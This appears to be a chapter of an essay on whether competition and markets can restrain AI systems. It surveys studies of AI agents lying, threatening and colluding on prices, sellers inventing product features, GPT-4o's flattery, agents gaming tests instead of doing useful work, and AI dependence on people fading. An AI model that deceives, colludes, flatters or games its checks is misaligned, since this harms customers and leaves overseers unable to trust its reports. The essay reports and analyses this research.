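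Competing agents may also mislead each other. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied agents that ran rival vending machines for a simulated year, usually four to a location. The agents could email one another, and 12.6% of their 2,583 emails contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. The rate ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across models, and the models that made the most money weren't noticeably more or less honest than the rest.

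About two thirds of these emails contained false claims, many of which may have been mistakes. The main judge model checked summaries of the agents' reasoning for 131 of them and found no stated intention to deceive. All 137 false claims about payments concerned something the agent could have looked up in its bank records, and usually had looked up within the previous day.

Collusion was more often deliberate. In one email, an agent invited a rival to charge $2.50 for snacks and $3 for water, to keep "margins healthy for everyone". Collusion made up only about a fifth of the misaligned emails, but it probably matters most to customers, because they gain little by switching to a rival that has agreed to charge the same price.

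Twelve of the models had also run a vending machine with no competitors. They made $3,076 on average when alone and $1,447 with rivals. Some drop is to be expected, since sharing customers would reduce anyone's profit. These profit figures can't show whether competition made the agents less honest, because an agent on its own had no rivals to email.

### Making lies expensive

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of keeping AI sellers honest: ratings and warranties. GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers, and the platform fixed the prices. A seller made $4 by selling a good product honestly and $6 by selling a bad product as a good one. The deceived buyer lost $4.

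In one version of the market, buyers could only rate sellers. In the other, a seller could also offer a warranty by depositing $8, which a deceived buyer could claim for a fee of $1. If deceived buyers make a claim with probability *p*, a seller who lies under warranty earns on average

6 − 8*p*.

This is less than the $4 from honesty whenever *p* is above a quarter, so the warranty can deter lying even if most cheated buyers don't claim.

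With ratings alone, buyers made an average of 357 purchases per run, and in 45.8 of them got a bad product described as a good one. With warranties, this happened in 14.0 of 462 purchases, and both buyers and sellers were better off.

Lei and colleagues also asked the sellers in the ratings-only market about their plans. Every seller intended to take advantage of the final rounds, like the coffee roaster who secretly planned to retire at Christmas. Warranties don't have this weakness, because losing the deposit costs as much in the last round as in the first.

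The researchers then sent the sellers messages about financial pressure. In the market with warranties, sellers stopped lying altogether when the messages warned of higher platform fees, and made about one deceptive sale per run when the messages described a debt crisis. When the messages described a price war, sellers made 8.0 deceptive sales per run, not far below the 9.8 in the market without warranties. Lei and colleagues conclude that warranties are most vulnerable when competition squeezes profits.

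This conclusion is shaky. The platform still fixed the prices, so sellers got messages about a price war but never faced one. A real price war wouldn't have made lying under warranty more profitable in this market either. If the price of a good product fell by $3, an honest sale would earn $1 and an unpunished lie $3, so lying would still earn $2 more, as before. Klein and Leffler's theory predicts that a price war would weaken *reputation*, because sellers would have less future profit to protect. Each market was run only five times, and the results varied a lot between runs, so the price-war result may be due to chance. GPT-4o may also have been playing the role of a desperate seller.

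A warranty only works if someone can check whether the seller's claims are true, and a platform often can't. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty that relies on complaints instead. Their AI merchants wrote listings for products from real catalogues. Even when merchants were told to be honest, 63 to 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were invented. They rarely invented features for a distinctive product, but did so much more often when rivals were selling the same thing. AI buyers preferred a listing with one invented feature to an honest listing at least 80% of the time.

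When a merchant's complaint rate *D* goes above a threshold *τ*, the platform lowers its rating by

*c* × (1 + *λr*) × (*D* − *τ*).

Here *r* is the merchant's current rating, from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall severity. The threshold, about 7.5%, allows for satisfied customers who complain by mistake. The number *λ*, about 3.6, makes the penalty up to 4.6 times as harsh for highly rated merchants, because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully and so complain less. In their simulation, honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong penalty with no threshold.

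The penalty alone barely changed how much the merchants lied. They lied much less when a fall in their rating also triggered a note to reconsider whatever might have caused it. The note didn't mention honesty, and a more general note sent at the same moments had almost no effect. When the merchants could also remember the lesson, the share of invented features fell by about 60 percentage points in the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

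Klein and Leffler assume that sellers work out what cheating will cost them, but these AI sellers had to be prompted to think about it. They still lost customers when their ratings fell, which protected some buyers even from sellers that learned nothing from the loss.

A platform that can observe quality directly has a simpler option. Tang and colleagues suggest that a tool store could show what each tool has returned next to the seller's description.

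### An update that users liked

ChatGPT users have already helped train a model to behave in ways they later complained about. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most of them were using. People soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons users can press after an answer. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Besides flattering people, the new version sometimes validated their doubts, fuelled their anger or encouraged them to act on impulse.

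Before the launch, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery, and it went ahead because users had responded well, which it later called the wrong decision.

A thumbs-up is a proxy for a useful answer, with a flaw similar to that of counting searches at Bing. Someone who asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant may give a thumbs-up because they enjoy hearing that it's a brilliant idea, and the restaurant may fail years later.

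OpenAI was trying to please its customers, and their approval helped cause the model's flattery. Their complaints also got it fixed within days, which is quick compared with the Nigerian railways. But the flattery was so crude that people shared examples as jokes. A model that flattered people a little more subtly might have kept its high ratings and stayed in ChatGPT.

### Developers have rivals too

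AI developers also compete with each other, and some kinds of safety are hard to sell. A business will pay more for an AI agent that doesn't delete its files. It has less reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger make a weapon, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

Suppose six more weeks of safety work would cost a developer $1 billion in lost sales and prevent $3 billion of harm on average. If the developer would otherwise pay for a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, the work would save it only $300 million. A developer that cares only about profit would skip the work, and one that does it may lose customers to a rival that didn't.

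The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, reviews what developers do to manage risks. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. The plans differ in which risks they cover and in what would trigger action. Most such efforts are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have started to make some of them legal requirements. There is no established way to check a company's decision, before a release, that the remaining risk is acceptable. There is also little evidence about how well any of these practices work. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the international report also finds that developers' economic incentives hinder transparency.

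If outsiders can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, customers who value care can't reward it. Companies may still have reasons to publish safety plans, such as reassuring large customers or heading off stricter laws, and some of their leaders are personally worried about the risks.

A developer can also choose to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

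Shleifer would probably compare Anthropic to Nike, which earns enough from its brand to give up some profit for ethical reasons. The delay may also help Anthropic's business if large customers prefer a careful supplier. It is too early to know whether Anthropic will lose sales or whether other developers will follow its example.

Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the training delay, and its rivals don't have to wait. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by two or three days.

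## Can markets restrain AI systems that have the wrong goals?

In *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett (2024) argued that market forces and regulation will shape AI values more than developers' personal values will. Companies usually give customers what they want, because rivals replace the ones that don't. This pressure had already influenced commercial models such as GPT-4, and Barnett saw no strong reason why it should stop as AI becomes more capable. On this view, we should worry more about the markets and laws AI companies operate under than about the character of the people who run them.

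The post concedes that training AI is so expensive that only a few companies may be able to do it, which would make them harder for rivals to replace. A government might also take over AI development, or developers might become rich enough to have a lot of political power. One reader replied that whoever is best at using powerful AI could upset even the state's monopoly on force, in which case customers' wishes might have little influence.

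Barnett also assumed that developers will have solved the technical problem of giving an AI system the goals they choose. The argument is therefore about who chooses those goals, and it doesn't cover whether a market could restrain a system misaligned with its users or owners. Two recent mathematical models address that question. In one, a user can choose among several biased AI advisers. In the other, a company's AI agent spends part of its time gaming tests.

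### Advisers with different biases

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) explain how several advisers that are each misaligned with a user can serve that user about as well as one aligned adviser. In their example, a doctor gets treatment advice from AI systems made by different drug makers. Each system favours treatments that work, but also favours its own maker's drug.

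Suppose drug A would do a patient 70 points of good and drug B 60, and each maker's adviser adds 20 points to its own drug. Adviser A scores the drugs at 90 and 60, while adviser B scores them at 70 and 80. Adviser B prefers the wrong drug, but the average scores are 80 and 70, which preserves drug A's real advantage of 10 points. The biases cancel because a sale for one maker is a lost sale for the other.

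The general condition is that some weighted average of the AI systems' goals, plus or minus a constant, is within a small error, *ε*, of the user's goal for every action the user might take and every situation they might be in. No single system's goal has to be close to the user's, and nobody has to know the weights.

The average matters, even though the doctor never calculates it, because it determines whether some maker would gain by being honest. Suppose every system on offer gives worse advice than an honest one would. Any maker could switch to honest advice, and the doctor would then choose its system. If no maker wants to switch, each must prefer the results of the bad advice, so every weighted average of their goals must favour the bad advice too. But one of those averages matches the doctor's goal, and the doctor does better with honest advice. So at least one maker must gain by switching.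 For example, if bad advice has led doctors to prescribe drug B to everyone, the maker of drug A can sell more by showing them which patients need drug A.

Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result. Each describes an equilibrium, a situation where no provider can do better by changing its own system while the others keep theirs.

In one version, the user consults every system and draws exactly the right conclusions from their reports. If a single aligned system could have told this user enough to find the best action, the user does about as well in any equilibrium, falling short by at most 2*ε*.

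Another version allows for a less calculating user, who honestly reports their current beliefs to each system and usually picks the action that looks best. It also assumes, roughly, that the user's knowledge and the AI systems' knowledge overlap and aren't useful only in combination. The shortfall also depends on how long the conversations last and how reliably the user picks the best action.

The remaining version is closest to how businesses buy software. The user tries every system, then signs up for the best one and uses nothing else. The shortfall is again at most 2*ε*, however the user's knowledge relates to the systems'.

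This all depends on the providers responding to each other. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor always prefers a conviction and the defence lawyer always prefers an acquittal, but their goals add up exactly to the judge's. If each lawyer acts as if the other didn't exist, the prosecutor says nothing, because a judge with no information will convict. The defence lawyer identifies every innocent defendant, but passes off half of the guilty ones as innocent too. The judge can't tell these two groups apart and acquits both, so a third of all verdicts are wrong, the same as if the judge had convicted everybody without listening to either lawyer. A prosecutor who knew what the defence lawyer was doing would have a good reason to expose the guilty defendants being passed off as innocent.

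### When every adviser has the same bias

The drug makers' biases cancel only if every treatment earns money for one of them. Suppose the patient would do best with rest and no drug, which is worth 72 points. Neither maker earns anything from rest, so both advisers score it at 72, while drug A still averages 80. Changing the weights doesn't help, because every weighted average puts at least one drug ahead of rest. A doctor who consulted ten drug makers could still prescribe too many drugs.

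AI companies might all share a bias towards keeping users engaged. For someone chatting with an AI system late at night, going to sleep might be worth 10 points and carrying on 4. If every provider adds 8 points for carrying on, each one scores carrying on at 12 and sleep at 10, and any average of their scores is the same. The proof then fails, however many providers share the bias, because no provider gains by being the first to suggest going to bed.

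Ordinary competition might still help. The providers in the model care about what the user ends up doing, but they gain nothing from being the one the user picks. A real company wants to take users from its rivals, and it might do this by wasting less of their time. This works only if people notice the difference and prefer the less engaging system. We can't count on that, because ChatGPT users seemed to like the flattering update when OpenAI first tried it on a few of them.

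### How different are the biases?

Collina and colleagues tested whether a combination of misaligned systems comes closer to what people want than any single system does. In one test, an AI model told to act like an ordinary person rated 1,000 moral scenarios. The researchers then made 100 imperfect copies by rewording the instructions. The best weighted combination of the copies had about half the squared error of the best single copy. In a similar test with real viewers' film ratings, the error fell by more than 70%. Combinations of nine language models also matched individual Americans' survey answers better than the best single model did. Simple averages did much worse than weighted combinations, and on films they did worse than the best single copy.

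The researchers also simulated small markets with up to six providers and worked out the equilibria. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees. In most cases, going from one provider to two made a big difference to how well the user did.

The tests of moral and film ratings are fairly easy for the theory to pass. The copies all came from rewording instructions to AI models, so we can't learn much from them about rival companies with different interests. The tests also measure average error, whereas the theorem's *ε* is the largest gap in any situation.

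The theory's conditions are harder to meet if we rely on random mistakes cancelling out. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many systems are enough if every developer aims at the user's goal and misses independently of the others. For a user with 10 possible actions in 100 possible situations, about 530 systems are enough for a 95% chance of keeping *ε* below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fewer might be enough in practice, but there aren't hundreds of independent AI developers.

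Existing AI systems also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging forecasts from any number of equally accurate models would remove at most 23% of the variance in their errors.

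A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may therefore overstate how diverse a set of models is.

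These are mostly mistakes about facts, and two systems that make the same factual mistakes could still favour different companies. Qureshi describes research by Owain Evans in which Claude estimated the chance that the AI investment bubble will burst. Claude gave lower estimates when the user said they might invest in Anthropic, its developer, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. If every company's model favoured its own maker, users could learn a lot by comparing them. Comparing models helps much less with flattery, because any company that trains its models on users' approval could end up with models that flatter.

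### Who benefits from the theorem

The theorem assumes that users know how each system behaves and, except in the version with the less calculating user, make the best possible use of the information it gives them. By contrast, the simulated buyers in El and Zou's experiment sometimes received misleading sales pitches and had no way to check them. The theorem also assumes that providers can't change a system after releasing it. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised and say that real participants couldn't do all the calculations it requires.

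It also covers only a single user, or many users who all want the same thing. Four of the five researchers extended it to users with different goals in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026). They found that a similar guarantee holds for every user if providers can tailor their systems to each person, but that it can fail if everybody gets the same system.

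To see why, suppose one provider wants Ann to be well informed but cares more about keeping Ben uninformed. A second provider has the same preferences with Ann and Ben swapped. If they can tailor their answers to each person, the first will inform Ann and the second will inform Ben. If each has to give everyone the same answers, both may prefer to say nothing useful, and then Ann and Ben learn nothing.

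This is the reverse of the result for Hirschman's alert and inert customers, where the inert ones were safer if the café had to treat everyone alike. The results differ because Ann and Ben are both fully alert. If some people in a market don't notice bad advice, a provider that knows who they are could tailor its advice to exploit them.

The theorem protects only users. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, it is about direct alignment, not social alignment. Competition between garages also served the driver with the dirty car well. If someone wants help writing scam emails, and the providers' goals average out to something close to that person's, competition will provide good help.

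A bias that all developers share can therefore be useful to other people. If every developer is strongly opposed to helping with scams, no weighted average of their goals will match the scammer's, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the scammer. But a single developer that doesn't mind helping with scams may be enough to change that.

### An agent that games its tests

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studied an AI agent that is misaligned with the owner of the company that uses it. The owner wants working software, for example, but the agent also values passing performance tests, and it can sometimes pass them without producing software that works. The owner knows this but can't control how the agent uses its computing capacity. The agent chooses how much capacity to divert so as to maximise

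*J* = *m*(*X*) × *Π*(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*).

- *A* is the capacity that the company gives the agent, and *b* is the part the agent diverts to gaming tests. That leaves *A* − *b* for useful work.
- *Π*(*A* − *b*) is the company's profit, which depends on how much useful work the agent does.
- *f*(*b*) is the agent's proxy score from the tests. Diverting more capacity raises the score, but each extra unit adds less than the one before.
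- *m*(*X*) is the share of profit that the company can expect to keep, given the total amount *X* that all agents in the economy divert. More diversion makes a common disaster more likely, such as a failure that spreads through systems many companies share. If the disaster has probability *q* and leaves everybody with a fraction *ρ* of their income, then *m* = 1 − *q* + *ρq*.

The agent keeps diverting capacity until another unit would raise its test score by as much as it lowers expected profit. So anything that makes useful work more profitable reduces diversion.

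Diversion makes the remaining useful work more valuable. With the numbers Pinter uses to illustrate the model, output falls by 13% if every agent diverts half of its capacity. Companies then want fewer engineers, so wages also fall by 13%, until everybody has a job again. But another unit of useful capacity now adds 74% more to profit than before, partly because useful capacity is scarcer and partly because the engineers who work with it are cheaper. This gives the agents a reason to divert less.

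Most of this restraint doesn't come from the market. If only one company's agent diverted half of its capacity, wages wouldn't change, but another unit of useful work would still add 59% more to that company's profit. Lower wages account only for the rise from 59% to 74%, and they leave the engineers worse off. The model also assumes that companies can't produce anything without useful AI, so the last bit of useful capacity is extremely valuable and the agents never divert everything.

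### How shared risk weakens the restraint

The common disaster reduces profit but not the agent's test score. An agent that passes a test today keeps the credit even if a disaster ruins the company next month. When agents across the economy divert more, the risk of disaster rises and companies can expect to keep less of their profit. This makes useful work less attractive compared with gaming tests, so each agent diverts even more, which raises the risk again.

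With the same numbers, three different levels of diversion are consistent with what agents expect:

| Capacity diverted | Chance of the disaster | Share of profit a company can expect to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 18% |
| 87% | 99% | 2% |

If agents expect very little diversion, they expect profits to survive, so useful work pays and they divert little. If they expect a lot of diversion, profits will probably be lost anyway, so they might as well collect test scores. Both outcomes are stable, in that small errors in agents' expectations tend to correct themselves. The middle outcome is a tipping point, where a small change in expectations leads to one of the other two. Pinter doesn't model how an economy would move between these outcomes, and the numbers are extreme, since the disaster destroys 99% of income.

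The risk is also an externality. A company that installs more AI capacity pays for it, but everybody shares the extra risk. The company also ignores that when all companies expand together, they push wages up and weaken the restraint on their agents. In one of Pinter's examples, people would be best off if companies installed 14% less capacity than they choose to.

Installing less AI isn't always better, because when the model has two industries, more AI in one can reduce diversion in the other. If AI helps to make more phones, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which can draw software agents back to useful work. A tax on AI capacity can therefore help in one industry and do harm in another.

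Companies can also pay for better checks, such as hidden tests that are harder to game. This reduces diversion, but the benefit shrinks when every company does it, because more useful work raises wages and makes further useful work less profitable. Pinter finds that people are still better off if companies move a little spending from AI capacity to checks.

### An agent that doesn't value profit

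The restraint works only because the agent is assumed to care somewhat about profit. Pinter suggests it might care because the company's revenue pays for its computing power. An agent that didn't value profit at all would divert everything it could, however far wages fell.

A small change in what agents value can greatly change how they behave. In the example with three outcomes, if agents valued profit about 15% less, only the outcome with very high diversion would remain. If they valued test scores 13% less, there would be an outcome with no diversion. The agents would still be misaligned with their owners, but they would no longer gain from gaming the tests. An owner who saw only this good behaviour might conclude that the agents' goals were fine.

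We don't know how much real agents value profit, or whether it makes sense to describe them this way. To get some idea of realistic numbers, Pinter had versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok each give three assessments of an imaginary group of 10,000 software companies over one year. The models estimated how much capacity agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a disaster would be if agents diverted 10%, and how much income would survive it.

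With the models' central estimates, there was only one possible outcome each time. Agents diverted 1% to 7% of capacity, and the chance of a disaster was 0.1% to 1.3%. Shared risk added almost nothing to diversion. But Pinter points out that the low diversion mostly reflects the language models' initial assumptions. The models also produced worse scenarios, and in two of them the chance of a disaster was about 68% and 83%.

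Language models are an odd source for these numbers because they have no data on how much capacity agents divert across thousands of companies, and they are being asked how much AI systems like them misbehave. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory and suggests measuring how much capacity real agents divert and how they respond to prices and rewards.

### Which assumptions do the work

Collina and colleagues rely on differences between AI systems and on users who can tell which system serves them best. The systems don't have to seek profit. But the weighted-average condition excludes the case that many people worry about most, in which every provider gains from the same harm to the user.

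Pinter's agents all have the same flaw, so the theorem about different biases would be no help against them. Companies in the main model also can't switch to an AI provider whose agents divert less, a possibility Pinter leaves for future work. The agents are restrained because they value profit and, in this model, the only way to make a profit is to produce something useful. If a company could make more money by polluting a river or passing dirty cars, an agent that valued profit would have a reason to help.

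Both models also require the AI systems to value something that overlaps with what people want. If every system valued only its own test scores, no average of their goals would come close to a user's goals, and none of them would give up any capacity for the sake of profit. Such systems might still do useful work while they needed a company's income to pay for their computing power.

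## What if companies or AI systems no longer need people?

Many companies never sell anything to the public. A steelmaker sells to a machine maker, which sells to a battery factory, and market discipline makes the steelmaker useful to people only because somebody at the end of the chain wants a car. If machines replaced the people along this chain, including the final buyer, the companies might keep trading without serving anyone. Nobody has observed such an economy, so researchers study it using scenarios, mathematical models and simulations. These can show what might happen under certain assumptions, but not how likely that outcome is.

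### A battery company with nobody in it

Scott Alexander's 2016 Slate Star Codex essay *Ascended Economy?* describes how companies could stop needing people. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes to improve the world, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A parent then buys one of the cars to take a child to football practice.

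The company then replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business software, because each change raises profits. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Finally, the parents stop being customers too, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Economic growth could look healthy throughout, even though the batteries eventually have no end use.

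Alexander didn't expect this to happen. He thought superintelligent AI would probably transform the world before anyone could build a whole economy around it.

### Two companies that trade only with each other

In his simplest version, one company uses mining robots to produce steel, and another uses steel to produce mining robots. Each will sell to anyone for money, but will also accept the other's product as payment.

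Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and mines enough ore for 12 tonnes before it wears out. A hundred robots then provide ore for 1,200 tonnes of steel, enough for 120 new robots. After ten rounds there are more than 600 robots, and no person has bought anything. If each robot mined only enough ore for 9 tonnes, the number of robots would shrink by a tenth each round, and the two companies would need a subsidy to keep going.

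Real robots also need electricity, computer chips and land. A power company would accept steel as payment only if it could use the steel or sell it to somebody who could. So a closed loop has to either include a supplier of everything it uses or sell something outsiders want, which would make it depend on customers again. Alexander didn't feel able to judge whether a loop that large could form, but pointed out that one would be enough.

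He also gave a good reason to doubt it. The first companies had to sell to people, because no other companies existed. Later companies sold to those companies, and so on. Nobody wants a pair of companies that serve only each other, so nobody would pay to set one up, and such a pair could arise only by accident. The same goes for ownership. Funds may own companies that own other companies, but people put up the original money, so people should still be the "stockholders of last resort".

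Those owners have a reason to break the loop. In the example, the companies produce 200 tonnes more steel in the first round than they need to replace their robots, and an owner could sell that surplus to buy a yacht. But companies that pay their owners grow more slowly. If one loop reinvests its whole surplus and another pays out half, the first grows 38-fold in twenty rounds and the second less than sevenfold. As in Alchian's account of selection, companies that reinvest everything come to dominate, whether or not anybody planned it. Their owners might only be delaying their spending, as long as a person still owns the shares and can collect later.

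A rich person could also create an owner that isn't human, such as an automated charity that pays for mathematics research for ever. Alexander thought such owners would matter only in proportion to their money, which would probably be a small share of the total.

He worried more about long chains of companies in which each drifts slightly from what the next one wants. If each company's work were 99% useful to its buyer, and the losses multiplied, work done a hundred links away would be only 37% useful to the person at the end. The losses don't have to multiply, because a car maker that gets bad batteries can change supplier, and a driver can reject a bad car however many companies worked on it. But buyers can correct only the drift they notice. Alexander's example was the race for faster trading, in which people were considering floating platforms halfway between New York and London to profit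 from the time light takes to cross the Atlantic. Everyone who built such a platform would have a satisfied customer, but he couldn't say whose needs it would serve, or how much of an economy could consist of such projects.

### Why it matters that people work

An economy could stop serving most people even without closed loops. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments treat people fairly well partly because they need people's work, spending and consent, and that AI could gradually remove this need.

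A café serves a commuter because the commuter has $5, and the commuter has $5 because an employer needs the commuter's work. So the café's reason to serve its customers depends on employers needing workers. If AI systems did the work more cheaply and the commuter lost their income, they would still be free to go to another café, but no café would lose a sale when they left.

Governments also need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials, and they need most people to obey the law without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues point to governments funded by oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Profits from AI could have a similar effect. Automated police and soldiers would also remove the risk that human ones refuse an order.

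The obvious remedy for lost wages is to tax AI profits and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this moves the problem from the economy to politics. People would depend on the government for their income at a time when it no longer needed the taxes on their wages. They might still have the vote, but politicians would have fewer reasons to respect it.

None of this requires an AI system to seek power. Companies that insist on human decisions may lose business to faster ones that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states.

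Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. If people start with all the income in an economy, and their income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold, they are twice as rich but control only 2% of spending. This is relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if they can no longer afford what they need. If AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until food and housing cost ten times as much, people with twice the income can buy only a fifth as much food and housing as before.

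American workers' share of income has been falling, though it is still far from zero. Workers in non-farm businesses received 52.8% of the value of output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives 53.0% for the third quarter, also as the lowest on record, so the bureau had presumably revised the second-quarter figure upwards. Across the whole economy, pay and benefits came to 49.6% of income in the third quarter, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026).

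The same article dates the start of the long decline to the 1970s and links it to weaker unions and globalisation, among other things, so we can't tell from these figures how much AI has contributed. They are consistent with the early part of Kulveit and colleagues' account, but also with many other accounts.

### Who would still be a customer?

The main objection is that people can have income other than wages. The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if machines did all the work, the income would go to the machines' owners, who by default would be people. Competition gives owners no reason to hand over their property, since they can let AI systems make every business decision and still keep the profits. Even if AI systems earned wages, they could be copied so cheaply that competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could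 tax whatever was left.

On this view, companies would still have human customers, but fewer of them. The post predicts that power would become extremely concentrated in a few people's hands, and offers a guess that this is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power to well-aligned AI systems. It also says that a gradual process would give people time to notice problems and respond.

This is a strong reply to the idea of an economy with no human customers, but it offers little to people who own no capital. Suppose a tenth of the population owns all the capital, and everyone earns the same wage. When wages are 60% of income, the owners get 46% of the total (40% from capital and 6% from wages). If wages fall to zero, they get everything. Companies would then compete hard to please the owners, and market discipline could work well for them. Everyone else would depend on tax-funded support,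 charity or relatives.

Concentrated ownership of capital affects inequality more as capital earns a larger share of income. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell notes that two companies grow 60 to 80% of America's carrots, but this hardly affects inequality because carrots bring in so little of the country's income. Capital, by contrast, has historically earned 20 to 40% of income in rich countries.

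Owners may also spend too little to replace what workers used to spend. In the model from *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a company that automates a job keeps all the savings but shares the lost sales with its rivals. Suppose a machine does a $100 job for $40, and the worker's lost wages reduce spending on the industry's products by $45. The owners save $60, so they would have to spend three quarters of it on those products to make up the difference. The paper finds that under realistic assumptions owners spend too little to replace the lost sales, so companies automate more than is good for them as a group.

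Owners may invest the rest, perhaps in more machines. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models the conditions under which automation can pay for its own expansion without relying on workers' savings. It treats this as a separate question from whether machines can do all the work or whether people still have jobs. People could still own all of such an economy, in which case it wouldn't be a closed loop in Alexander's sense.

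Wages may not disappear, however. Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, gives an example in which workers end up with almost all income. A consumer's satisfaction is

10(1 − *e*^−*K*) + (1 − *e*^−*L*),

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods and *L* is the amount of human work. Both become less valuable at the margin as people get more of them, and prices follow their value at the margin. If *L* stays at 1, workers receive 9% of spending when *K* is 1, 52% when *K* is 5, and almost 99% when *K* is 10. Machine-made goods become so plentiful that they cost next to nothing, and people spend their money on what is still scarce.

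For this to happen, people have to want something from human workers that machines can't copy, such as a live performance, and buyers have to run out of uses for what machines make. Someone with ten coats may not want another, but a company that can always use more computing power may keep buying it indefinitely.

Ownership might not protect the owners either. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* accepts that people could live comfortably off an AI-run economy, but argues that owning capital would not guarantee it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* partly agrees for the case where AI systems are mildly misaligned with their owners. Someone might own a billion dollars of shares on paper while AI advisers choose the investments, vote the shares and tell the owner that everything is going well.

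### Rewarding the AI systems that helped

AI systems that still need people might have a reason to look after them, as the novelist Samuel Butler suggested of machines in 1863. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a mathematical model to show that needing people isn't enough to make AI systems helpful. If people repair every AI system that breaks down, unhelpful systems get the same repairs as helpful ones without the burden of helping.

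In the model, families of AI systems make copies of themselves. Each system can put all its resources into copying or use a fraction *c* of them to help people. In each generation (one round of training and deployment), a failure, such as a fault in shared software, hits the whole family at once with probability *p*. Either people or the family itself must then restore the systems. People restore a helpful system with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. They never make a mistake at *s* = 1, while at *s* = ½ helping makes no difference to whether they restore a system.

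Helping therefore works like insurance. It slows a family's growth in normal times but improves its chances of surviving a failure. Suppose people never make mistakes, the family can't restore itself, and helping uses 10% of a system's resources. After fifty generations with one failure, a family that never helps will have died out, and one that helps a fifth of the time will be about 13 times as large as one that always helps.

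If people offer no reward except restoration, the amount of helping that selection favours is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*a*/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative. The fraction *p*/*c* is the value of the insurance, which rises when failures are common and helping is cheap. The part containing 1 − *s* subtracts the help that unhelpful systems get by mistake. The part containing *a* subtracts the family's ability to restore itself, measured as a fraction of what people can do for it.

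Suppose *p* is 2% and *c* is 10%. Even if the AI systems can't restore themselves, selection then favours giving no help unless people are right more than about 86% of the time. Once the systems can do about a fifth as much for themselves as people can do for them, selection favours giving no help however accurate people are.

Customers discipline a company under similar conditions. Commuters who buy coffee from the nearest café, whether or not it is good, keep cafés in business but give them no reason to improve. Even customers who leave put little pressure on a supplier that has other income, such as the Nigerian railways.

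But customers have an advantage over the people in this example, because they pay every day and not only after a disaster. Lo and Zhao find that regular rewards can make systems help all the time, as long as the extra reward for helping at least replaces the resources that helping uses. If people reward the right systems 90% of the time, and helping uses 10% of a system's resources, a reward worth 12.5% of those resources is enough.

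#### How the need for people can fade

AI systems may become less dependent on people as they improve. A family could put resources into its own backups instead of into helping. In the model, selection favours dropping the help altogether, rather than gradually reducing it, once the same resources give the family more protection when used for backups. Growth in the number of systems can have the same effect without any new technology, because a fixed number of human repairers has to look after more of them.

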